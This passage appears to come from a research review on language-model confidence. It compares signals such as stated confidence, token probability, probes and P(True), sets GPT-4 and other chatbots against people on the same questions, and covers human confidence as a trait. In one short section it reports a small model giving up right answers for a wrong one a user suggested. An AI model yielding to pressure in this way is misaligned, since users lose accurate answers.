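| Label and answer-or-pass choice | 0.25 |

Clustering explains some of this, because 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. But the models' stated confidence also contradicted their choices about when to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, which is positive when *p* is above 2/3. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore always answer, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

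Larger models can also be sensitive to wording. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answers of a Claude Sonnet model and a DeepSeek model fixed and varied only the request for a rating. Depending on the model and wording, the ratings for 4–9% of answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.93 with one variant and to 0.91 with another, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.92 to 0.94 with a paraphrase. These changes in AUROC could be due to chance, because the two models made only eight and nine errors.

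### Different signals from the same answers

The choice of signal can matter much more than the wording. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four confidence signals on 195 answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, gave to open trivia questions. One signal was a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right, and tested on questions it had not been trained on.

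The user then told the model that it was wrong and named a plausible but incorrect answer. Tran measured the same signals again on the model's second answers:

| Signal | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

On the first answers, stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, while the other three signals separated them well. Question difficulty, answer format and marking errors can't explain the gap, because all four signals refer to the same answers. Chance is also unlikely to explain a difference of almost 0.29, since the sample includes about 80 wrong answers.

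After the objection, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability. The model's accuracy fell from 59% to 44% because it often replaced a right answer with the wrong one the user had suggested. P(True) fell by an average of 0.85 on answers that changed from right to wrong, so it still identified errors. The probe's score tended to rise on wrong answers that the model kept, which made it less useful. Tran suggests that token probability partly reflects how fluently a model repeats itself.

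The two columns contain partly different answers, so differences between them don't come from confidence alone. Tran also found that signals disagreed in four other models, but not in the same pattern. The results therefore don't show that P(True) is generally the most robust signal.

A model's stated confidence may reflect whether it will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tested GPT-4o and three open models on multiple-choice questions, without extended reasoning. The probability of the option letter predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80, compared with 0.51–0.68 for a stated number. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated numbers typically predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median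 difference of 0.20 in AUROC, compared with 0.02 for the option letter's probability.

Agreement among repeated answers can be more informative than stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two on 842 questions using resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels:

resolution = the average of (accuracy at the answer's confidence level − overall accuracy)²

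Agreement had a resolution of 0.064, twice that of confidence stated with the five labels (0.032), but its calibration error was also about twice as high (0.068 compared with 0.033). Ghosh and colleagues had calibrated both signals on other questions, and most of the resulting values for stated confidence were close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%. Values this close to overall accuracy keep calibration error low but give a user little help in finding errors. Some of both signals' resolution probably comes from pooling easier and harder question sets.

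Agreement among a model's replies can mislead when the model repeats the same misconception. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, all three extra replies supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79 for the two models, well below those of stated confidence. The best signal can also depend on the measure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. The sample was too small to establish either difference.

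The ranking of confidence signals can also change with the answer format. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the option letter had the best calibration and sensitivity, and confidence stated as a number had the worst calibration. When some of the models answered without options, the average token probability had a higher calibration error (0.54) than confidence expressed in phrases such as "probably" (0.49).

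Terranova and colleagues say the reversal occurs because token probability in a free-form answer reflects how fluent the text is. A study that used only token probability could therefore mistake a weakness of the signal for an effect of open questions. Models were better calibrated in English than in most of the other languages overall, but the size of the gap also depended on how the researchers measured confidence.

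### Twenty models under two probes

If sensitivity did not depend on the signal, models that do well with one signal should also do well with another. Cacioli's data can be used to test this on 20 models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, the models answered 452 two-choice questions on tasks such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer, they chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. In the other test, they answered four-choice MMLU questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

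The models' AUROCs on the two tests had a rank correlation of zero, and several models had opposite results:

- DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers in the first test, which made the choice useless as a filter. Its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and withdrew right answers about as often as wrong ones. Its AUROC on MMLU was also 0.77.
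- Gemma 3 12B withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, but its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.51.

Because the tests also differed in subject and number of options, researchers would have to use both probes on both sets of questions to find out whether the probe changed the ranking.

Noise may also have hidden a real relationship. Half of the models made fewer than 35 errors in the keep-or-withdraw test, and DeepSeek-R1 made only six. With 20 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.4. When the same 20 models answered a second sample of MMLU questions, their stated-confidence AUROCs correlated at 0.88 with the first results. Cacioli did not repeat the keep-or-withdraw test, so it is unknown whether its ranking is equally stable.

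The zero correlation is consistent with the finding that stated confidence predicts a later decision to show or withhold an answer, because Cacioli's correlation is across models and that finding is about answers from the same model. Even if every model withdrew its lowest-rated answers, the model with the best ratings could still withdraw too many or too few to rank highly.

### What to hold fixed

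A test of how difficulty or answer format affects calibration should measure confidence the same way throughout, with the same wording, scale and treatment of ties. If confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers, the number of samples and the level of randomness should also stay the same.

Researchers should compare confidence signals on the same answers as well as the same questions. Grimbly used one prompt to obtain token probabilities and another to obtain stated confidence, and in the African languages the two prompts produced the same option on only 73% of the questions. Stated confidence had a calibration error 0.13 higher than token probabilities. It remained worse when Grimbly kept only the questions on which both prompts led to the same answer, a check that was needed because the difference could have come from the answers.

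Missing ratings can also create a false result. When Cacioli's program found no confidence rating in a reply, it recorded 50. This happened in 980 of 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the first version of the study, the model had an AUROC of 0.53, so its confidence seemed unusually poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.80 when calculated from only the 518 usable ratings, though Cacioli warns that these were not a random sample of the questions.

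Keeping a signal constant is harder when the answer format changes. The probability of the chosen letter can't be lower than 0.50 with two options or 0.25 with four, while the token probability of an open answer has no such minimum and depends on wording. Agreement also changes, because ten blind guesses among four options must include at least three identical answers, while ten guesses on an open question may all be different. Guesses can therefore look more like knowledge on multiple-choice questions.

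Researchers can request stated confidence and P(True) in the same way in every format, although a reasoning model may solve the problem again before it replies. Comparing several signals on the same answers can help explain why AUROC falls on harder questions. If it falls for stated confidence, P(True) and agreement alike, the choice of signal is unlikely to be the cause. If it falls for only one, the drop may reflect that signal more than the model's ability to recognise its errors.

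## People and models on the same questions

People and language models can both rate their confidence in an answer from 0 to 100, so researchers can give them the same questions and the same request for a rating. Comparing the results makes a model's AUROC easier to interpret. An AUROC of 0.75 looks poor if people reach 0.90 on the same questions and good if they reach 0.60.

### Eighty-seven people and 87 runs of GPT-4

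Yoshizawa and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 on 20 questions about Japanese geography, culture, nature and history, each written in two-choice, four-choice and open formats, for 60 in all. In September and October 2023, 87 Japanese speakers answered the questions in an online form and rated their confidence in each answer. In December 2025, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 in Japanese 87 times, at its default settings.

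| | Two-choice | Four-choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | | | |
| Accuracy | 73% | 73% | 52% |
| Mean confidence | 72% | 70% | 56% |
| Confidence when right | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| Confidence when wrong | 57% | 51% | 36% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Normalised information score | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| **GPT-4** | | | |
| Accuracy | 87% | 88% | 78% |
| Mean confidence | 95% | 97% | 93% |
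| Confidence when right | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Confidence when wrong | 91% | 99% | 85% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Normalised information score | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 was more accurate than people in all three formats but overconfident by 8, 9 and 15 points. People's mean confidence stayed within 4 points of their accuracy. They were overconfident only on the open questions, which were the hardest, as the hard-easy effect predicts.

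People and GPT-4 had similar AUROCs on two-choice and open questions, and neither difference was statistically significant. They differed more on four-choice questions, where GPT-4's AUROC was 0.40. This means that GPT-4 tended to give its wrong answers higher confidence (99% on average) than its right ones (96%).

Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that people's sensitivity is more stable across formats than GPT-4's, and that GPT-4 lacks robust metacognition or at least has a very different kind from people's.

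### Are people more stable?

People's AUROC also depended on the format, rising from two-choice to four-choice to open questions. Lucky guesses alone would produce the same order. If people had either known each answer or guessed blindly, their accuracy would imply AUROCs of 0.82, 0.94 and 1.00. Their actual scores were lower and closer together, probably because they were confident in some of their wrong answers.

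GPT-4's AUROC was 0.73 on two-choice questions and 0.78 on open questions, a smaller difference than between people's 0.70 and 0.81. The evidence that GPT-4 is less stable than people therefore comes entirely from the four-choice questions. Lucky guesses can't explain the four-choice result, because they pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it.

At 88% accuracy on 20 four-choice questions, GPT-4 made only two or three errors per run, so slightly lower ratings on a few right answers can produce an AUROC of 0.40. Suppose a run has 18 right answers and two wrong ones, and GPT-4 gives 100% confidence to both wrong answers and 14 of the right ones, and 80% to the other four. The 14 right answers tie with the wrong ones and the other four rank below them, so the AUROC is (14 × ½ + 4 × 0)/18 = 0.39. Mean confidence is 100% on wrong answers and about 96% on right ones, close to the reported figures.

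The 87 runs don't make up for the small number of errors, because they repeat one system on the same 20 questions. If each run had made its two or three errors on new questions, AUROC would typically have varied by about 0.2 between runs, but the actual standard deviation was 0.07. Tied ratings would also reduce the variation, but GPT-4 probably got mostly the same few questions wrong each time. If so, its roughly 200 wrong four-choice answers come from a handful of facts about Japan that it confidently got wrong, and another 20 questions could give a very different AUROC.

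Running GPT-4 87 times is like having one person answer 87 times, but Yoshizawa and colleagues treat each run as a separate participant. This gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵² for the four-choice difference. Such a low p-value shows that the difference would very likely reappear if they repeated the test with the same questions, but it is little evidence of whether the difference would appear with other questions.

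People also had help that GPT-4 didn't get. They answered the open questions first, then the two-choice ones, then the four-choice ones. Someone who has just read "Is Lake Biwa the largest lake in Japan?" has a candidate in mind when the four lakes appear, whereas GPT-4 had no memory of the other versions. People who know 52% of the answers and guess the rest among four options would get 64% right, but the participants got 73%. The question order could explain some of that difference, but recognising an answer they couldn't recall would also raise their score.

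### Skill and the information score

People and GPT-4 had similar AUROCs but may differ in efficiency, meaning how close each came to the AUROC of an ideal observer with the same accuracy. An ideal observer who gets 73% of two-choice questions right, as the people did, has an AUROC of about 0.70, and one who gets 87% right, as GPT-4 did, has about 0.83. People therefore reached the ideal, while GPT-4 fell about 0.10 short. This comparison is rough because knowledge questions fit the signal detection model poorly and GPT-4's clustered ratings create ties.

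The information score gives a different result on the two-choice questions, where GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people (0.27 against 0.21). But an ideal observer's information score also rises with accuracy, so the higher score doesn't show that GPT-4 monitors itself better.

The way Yoshizawa and colleagues calculated the score also inflates it. They divided each participant's ratings into high and low at the cut-off that gave the most information. With 20 answers, random ratings would score about 0.04 bits on average even if the cut-off were fixed in advance, and choosing the best of several cut-offs raises that figure. GPT-4's ratings on four-choice questions scored 0.048 bits, so they may have contained no information. People's ratings scored 0.16 to 0.34 bits.

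The inflation may also favour people. Their ratings were more spread out than GPT-4's, which were mostly near the top of the scale, so people probably had more cut-offs to choose from. Shuffling the ratings would show how large the effect is, but the published method doesn't include that step.

### Correlations across questions

For each of the 60 questions, Yoshizawa and colleagues also compared the share of right answers with mean confidence. The correlation was 0.83 for people and 0.33 for GPT-4. As the share of right answers went from 0% to 100%, people's confidence rose by about 52 points more than GPT-4's. Even on questions that GPT-4 never got right, its mean confidence was above 75%.

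The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4's confidence responded weakly to difficulty, but it favours people. Averaging over 87 people cancels much of the noise in individual ratings, while averaging over 87 runs of GPT-4 removes only the randomness between runs. If the model is confidently wrong about a fact, averaging does not remove the error.

When the researchers used each participant's or run's averages instead, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.53 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4. These analyses included a separate point for each format, so both correlations are partly due to people and GPT-4 being less accurate and less confident on open questions.

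### The authors' caveats and their data

Yoshizawa and colleagues tested only GPT-4 and asked only about Japan, so they warn that their results may not apply to other models or cultures. They also say that GPT-4's ratings may reflect poor calibration rather than a lack of metacognition, and that training on human preferences may have made the model overconfident. GPT-4, released in 2023, was already well behind the best models when they tested it.

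They also address whether the questions covered too narrow a range of difficulty, replying that the share of right answers ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%. They adjusted this share for guessing with the formula (share right − chance)/(1 − chance), so that 75% right on a two-choice question counts as 0.5. They then checked whether confidence in right answers rises and confidence in wrong answers falls as questions get easier, as happens for an ideal observer. People followed this pattern only in part, because their confidence in wrong answers rose again on the easiest quarter of the questions. GPT-4 followed it less closely than people did.

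The reply shows that the questions as a whole varied widely, but it doesn't solve the problem with the four-choice result, which is that GPT-4 made too few errors in that format.

The researchers have published the questions, their code, and all the answers from people and GPT-4. Anyone could therefore count how many different four-choice questions GPT-4 got wrong, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling questions instead of runs. They could also compare GPT-4 with only those people who were about as accurate, and recalculate the information score with one fixed cut-off and a correction for chance. They could use the same code to test a current model on the same questions, though that model might make even fewer errors.

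### Five tasks from football to trivia

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with chatbots on five different tasks. They used the best free version of each chatbot at the time:

- **Football.** From November 2023 to January 2024, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the winners of American football games.
- **Oscars.** In March 2024, 106 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners of nine film awards, each with five nominees.
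- **Sketches.** In May and June 2024, 164 people, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash said in their own words what 20 quick drawings showed.
- **Trivia.** In January and February 2025, 110 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 22 two-choice questions. One asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season.
- **University life.** In March 2025, 110 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 30 two-choice questions about an unnamed American university, designed so that nobody could look up the answers.

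The chatbots did the football task once a week and the other tasks 15 to 100 times. The table gives the AUROC for each group's pooled answers, with the average AUROC across individual people or runs in brackets.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 (0.62) | 0.55 (0.61) | 0.60 (0.62) | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.58 (0.68) | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.58 (0.63) | – | – |
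| Sketches | 0.79 (0.83) | 0.76 (0.77) | 0.74 (0.83) | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.50 (0.55) | 0.57 (0.60) | 0.62 (0.62) | 0.65 (0.66) | 0.48 (0.57) |
| University life | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.54 (0.55) | 0.58 (0.57) | 0.52 (0.53) | 0.54 (0.53) |

Cash and colleagues made 14 comparisons between a model and people, each in two ways, so their 28 results aren't independent. The model had a significantly higher AUROC in ten results, people did in four, and the difference wasn't significant in the other 14. With pooled answers, people never had a significantly higher AUROC. With averages of single people and runs, the model and people each had a significantly higher AUROC in four comparisons.

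Pooling can lower people's AUROC, because some people give higher ratings throughout without being more accurate. The averages, on the other hand, may be too high. Cash and colleagues calculated the AUROCs with pROC, a statistics package that by default determines for each curve whether high or low ratings should count as a sign of a right answer. If they kept that setting, it may have turned some AUROCs of 0.4 into 0.6, which could explain why Haiku's average on trivia was 0.57 when its pooled answers gave 0.48. Their code is public, so others could check.

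A nonsignificant difference is also weak evidence of equality, especially in the early tasks. ChatGPT made only 134 football predictions, and the 95% interval for its AUROC ran from 0.45 to 0.65.

Some of the models' advantage on trivia probably comes from knowing more. People got 52% of those questions right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If nearly all their answers were guesses, their AUROC would be only about 0.55 even if they knew exactly which ones were guesses. Claude Sonnet got 73% right, so it had more known answers to distinguish from guesses. Gemini doesn't fit this explanation, because it got only 45% right and still had an AUROC of 0.62.

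### Do people and models doubt the same answers?

Cash and colleagues also correlated people's average confidence in each item with the models'. On the sketches, the correlation was 0.88 for ChatGPT and 0.48 for Gemini. On the university questions, the correlations for the four models ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. On trivia, they ranged from 0.17 to 0.46, and only Claude Sonnet's was statistically significant.

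Accuracy followed a similar pattern. People and ChatGPT mostly got the same sketches wrong (a correlation of 0.87), but on trivia, people's accuracy on a question was largely unrelated to the models' accuracy. The similarity in confidence may therefore arise mainly because the same questions are hard for both. These correlations are imprecise because each task had only 20 to 30 items.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, generated yes-or-no reasoning questions and used them to compare people with five models, including GPT-4o and o1. Across questions, people's average confidence was almost uncorrelated with the models' (0.08). Each person answered ten of the 2,000 questions, so the human average for a question may come from few ratings, which would weaken the correlation.

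Low overlap between the questions people are unsure about and those a model answers with low confidence can be useful. If the two are unrelated, the model is about as accurate as usual on the questions where people need help.

### Estimating the score before and after a task

In the last three tasks, Cash and colleagues also asked for an estimate of the total number of right answers. Participants gave one estimate after a short practice round with feedback and another after the main round, which had no feedback. The averages were:

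| Task | Answerer | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
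| University life (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

ChatGPT and Gemini raised their estimates of their scores after every task, although their first estimates were already too high. Gemini's result on the sketches was the most extreme. It recognised fewer than one drawing in 20, yet raised its estimate from 10 to 14.

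People lowered their estimates every time. This made the estimates more accurate on the sketches and, less clearly, on the university questions. On trivia they lowered them too much, estimating 9.7 right answers when pure guessing would give 11.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of answering, for example from how easily an answer comes to mind, and that models have no such experience. Claude Haiku is an exception, because its estimates improved after both its tasks. Claude Sonnet's improved after trivia but got worse after the university questions.

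Estimating how many answers are right is a different skill from telling which ones are right. Gemini's confidence ratings for its individual guesses about the sketches had an AUROC of 0.74, almost the same as ChatGPT's, but its estimate of how many it got right was off by more than 13. The AUROC is uncertain because Gemini got only about 28 of its 600 guesses right.

### Similar sensitivity, different ratings

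Steyvers and Peters (2025) argue in their review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, that people and models both tend to be overconfident and can reach similar sensitivity. Their evidence for similar sensitivity is an earlier version of the work by Cash and colleagues, so the two papers don't support the claim independently.

Confidence may arise in similar ways in people and models. One theory holds that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other. Researchers use a similar idea when they measure a model's confidence by how much its answers to a question agree.

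Two answerers can reach the same AUROC in different ways, and Steyvers and Peters don't conclude that people and models share the same underlying processes. Human confidence is thought to depend on a separate evaluation of the information behind an answer, and models may make no such evaluation unless a prompt asks for it.

The results of Yoshizawa and colleagues conflict less with the case that people and models have similar sensitivity than their conclusions suggest. They also found similar AUROCs for people and GPT-4 on two-choice and open questions. Cash and colleagues used two-choice, five-choice and open tasks, so they didn't test the one format in which GPT-4 did badly.

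People's pooled AUROCs in the five tasks follow the same order by format. They were 0.50 to 0.52 on the three two-choice tasks, 0.58 on the task with five nominees and 0.79 on the open task. The tasks differ in many other ways, so format may not be the cause, but these results don't suggest that people's sensitivity is constant.

A model's confidence can track its accuracy even when it chooses among four options. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, on a multiple-choice test. That test used different questions and possibly a different confidence signal, so the comparison can't explain GPT-4's score of 0.40. But it suggests that the cause lies in the particular questions or ratings rather than in the format alone.

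People and models differ more clearly in how they use the scale. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, about a third of people's confidence ratings were 50%, the lowest rating that makes sense for a yes-or-no question. People got 66% of the questions right and had a mean confidence of 70%, while the models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points.

When people were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, and when they were 50% sure, they were right 54% of the time. GPT-4o and o1 were right about 80–86% of the time when they were 100% sure, but their accuracy fell by about 25 points when their confidence fell by 10. At 90% confidence, these models were therefore right roughly as often as people who were 50% to 60% sure.

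Sun and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become less sure. That is true of calibration, but because accuracy drops steeply as confidence falls, a slightly lower rating can mean that an answer is much more likely to be wrong. For the same reason, GPT-4's narrow range of ratings on the Japanese questions doesn't by itself lower its AUROC.

Researchers can also infer confidence from behaviour instead of using rating scales. *GRACE* (2025) describes live quiz contests between 17 human teams and the models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. A moderator reads out a question, and either side can interrupt as soon as it is confident enough to answer. Interrupting early is rewarded if the answer is right and is a sign of overconfidence if it is wrong. But the two sides decide when to interrupt differently, because a program makes the model interrupt when its token probabilities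 pass a threshold, while people can also take their opponents into account.

### Comparisons with newer models

More recent studies include models from 2025 and 2026, but their human samples are weak. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions about spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Its human comparison was one volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question.

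The Brier score, used for both the volunteer and the models, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, the volunteer 0.105, and GPT-5 between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on its reasoning effort. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing every answer with 25% confidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer had nearly the same Brier score, but the volunteer's confidence seems to have carried more information about which answers were right. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of answers right, compared with the volunteer's 70.5%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had rated its confidence at 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its ratings improved its score by 0.040. The volunteer would have scored 0.208 with a constant rating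 of 70.5%, so varying the ratings improved that score by 0.103.

Part of that gain must come from knowing which kinds of question are hard. The volunteer got 92% of the spatial questions right but only 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone who rated every question at the volunteer's success rate for its category would score about 0.157. The volunteer did clearly better, so the ratings probably also separated right answers from wrong ones within categories. The four category accuracies average 66%, not the reported 70.5%, so one of the figures must be wrong, but the conclusion holds with either.

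Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues (2024) made an earlier comparison in *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent*. They asked two people and five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to pick the best and worst responses in 20 coaching scenarios. They report that the models did better on every measure of metacognition. But there were almost no errors on the best responses, so those answers could show little about whether confidence was lower when an answer was wrong. On the worst responses, the people got 30% right and the models 40%, and neither group's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' real advantage was that they were less overconfident, by 21 points compared with 74 for the people.

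Oliveira (2026) tested a larger group of 69 people in *The Metacognitive Probe*, though 97% had a degree and 88% used AI every day. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, answered 24 questions, such as how many subway stations New York has, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.21 for people and ranged from 0.12 (GLM-5) to 0.55 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) for models.

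These figures don't show that the better models outperform people. The human result comes from 125 pooled answers, fewer than two per person, so differences in how people use the scale may have lowered it. With only 24 questions, the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash ran from 0.14 to 0.80, which includes the human result. In another task, the same model gave confidence ratings of 95 or 100 on all 12 questions, although the marking program counted four of its answers as wrong. At least one of the four was a marking error, caused by a middle initial in a Nobel laureate's name.

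GPT-4's AUROC of 0.40 on four-choice questions looks atypical compared with the results of larger tests of newer models, although those tests had no human participants. On the four-choice exam questions used by Cacioli, Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.81, Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.77. On the factual questions alone, which are the most similar to those about Japan, their scores were 0.82, 0.73 and 0.77. Newer models have since overtaken these three as well.

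Newer models don't always have higher AUROCs. When Nazzal gave the same two-choice medical cases to several OpenAI models, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92, but the smaller GPT-5 nano had only 0.64, below the older GPT-4.1 nano's 0.87. GPT-5's AUROC is based on only six errors, while GPT-5 nano made 31.

None of these studies gave newer models and a large group of people the same questions in several formats. Such a test would need questions hard enough for the models to make many errors but not so hard that people can only guess. Cash and colleagues' trivia questions were too hard for people, while the model Yoshizawa and colleagues tested made too few errors, even though it was already old.

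## Confidence as a trait in people

Group averages hide large differences between individuals. Some people are sure of nearly all their answers, while others doubt most of theirs. Some are also much better than others at telling which of their answers are wrong. Psychologists have long asked whether these differences are traits.

### What would count as a trait

A person's general level of confidence, usually measured as their average confidence rating, could be a trait. So could their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which is measured by the AUROC, meta-d' or the M-ratio. A person can be high on one and low on the other, so evidence that one is a trait isn't evidence that the other is.

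Either tendency would have to meet three conditions:

- People keep roughly the same rank on different tasks.
- They keep it when they take the test again on another day.
- Skill at the tasks doesn't explain it. Someone who is good at two tasks will tend to be confident on both and to have a high AUROC on both, even without any trait of confidence.

Researchers check the first two conditions by correlating people's scores.

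### The general level of confidence

Stankov (2018) argues in *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* that people's level of confidence is a broad trait. In earlier work, Kleitman and Stankov found that people's confidence ratings on five intelligence tests formed a single factor, separate from the factor for their accuracy. A factor is an underlying quantity that statisticians infer when several scores rise and fall together.

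Stankov also reports correlations for 1,727 high-school students who took four mathematics tests and rated their confidence in their answers:

| Pair of tests | Correlation of accuracy | Correlation of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number and algebra | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Number and geometry | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Number and statistics | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Algebra and geometry | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Algebra and statistics | 0.50 | 0.77 |
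| Geometry and statistics | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Skill explains part of the agreement in confidence, because accuracy and confidence on the same test correlated at 0.40 to 0.67. But skill can't explain all of the agreement. By a rough calculation from the same data, confidence on any two tests would correlate at only about 0.3 to 0.5 if a single mathematical ability were the only link between them.

The students' confidence wasn't closely tied to the particular test either. Accuracy in geometry correlated slightly more with confidence in algebra (0.44) than with confidence in geometry (0.40). Some psychologists still reject the idea that confidence is a broad trait, because each rating refers to a single answer. The mathematics tests can't show whether the trait extends to other subjects, since a student may be confident only about mathematics.

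In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (2022), Benwell, Mohr and colleagues compared two tasks with less in common. They analyzed data from 473 online participants. In one task, participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.4 seconds and chose the box with more dots. In the other, they chose which of two countries had the larger population. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. The 136 dot trials and 144 country questions both ranged from easy to hard.

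People's level of confidence correlated at 0.52 across the two tasks. Benwell and colleagues calculated this level from how much evidence a person needed before giving a higher rating, which is closely related to the average rating. Skill is unlikely to be the main cause of the correlation, because measured skill (d') correlated at only 0.26, and confidence that depended only on measured skill would have correlated about as weakly.

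Participants with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident on both tasks but no less accurate. Those with more compulsive symptoms and intrusive thoughts were more confident but less accurate. A habit of choosing high numbers on every scale might explain the link with compulsive symptoms, but it is a poor explanation for the link with anxiety and depression, because people who reported more of those symptoms gave lower confidence ratings.

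People's level of confidence also persists when they repeat a test. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 110 volunteers played a 100-trial game twice, typically two days apart, and their average confidence in the two sessions correlated at 0.87. Rahnev found a similar reliability, above 0.86, across days. Neither result shows that people keep their rank in confidence for years.

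Correlations across tasks are not always so high. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 young adults four tasks and found that average confidence correlated between 0.19 and 0.39 across tasks. Noise probably can't explain these low correlations, because average confidence is highly repeatable. People seem to have a general level of confidence, but who is more confident also depends on the task.

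### The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones

Studies of sensitivity disagree more. The highest correlation comes from Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, who tested 18 people on two visual tasks with 540 trials each. A trial worked like this:

1. Six striped patches appeared in a circle for a fifth of a second, and then appeared again half a second later.
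2. In one of the two displays, one patch differed from the rest. It had higher contrast in one task and a slightly different tilt in the other.
3. The participant chose the display with the odd patch and rated confidence from 1 to 6.
4. The difference became smaller after two right answers in a row and larger after a wrong one, which kept everyone at about 71% correct.

Everyone had about the same accuracy, so people with better eyesight didn't get a higher AUROC just for making fewer guesses. Across the two tasks, people's AUROCs correlated at 0.71 and their average confidence at 0.70. Their skill, measured by the smallest difference they could detect, correlated at only 0.05.

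Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, took this as evidence that metacognitive ability is stable within individuals and independent of skill. Earlier memory research had found little sign of a stable ability, possibly because it used too few trials.

With only 18 people, however, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.36 to 0.88. Song and colleagues also point out that their two tasks were similar, since both were visual and used the same procedure. People's habits in using the rating scale may also have contributed to the correlation, because those who give most answers the same rating will have a lower AUROC on both tasks.

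Mazancieux and colleagues chose more varied tasks, all with two options and 40 trials each:

- **Word pairs.** Participants studied 40 pairs of words, then saw one word from each pair and chose its partner.
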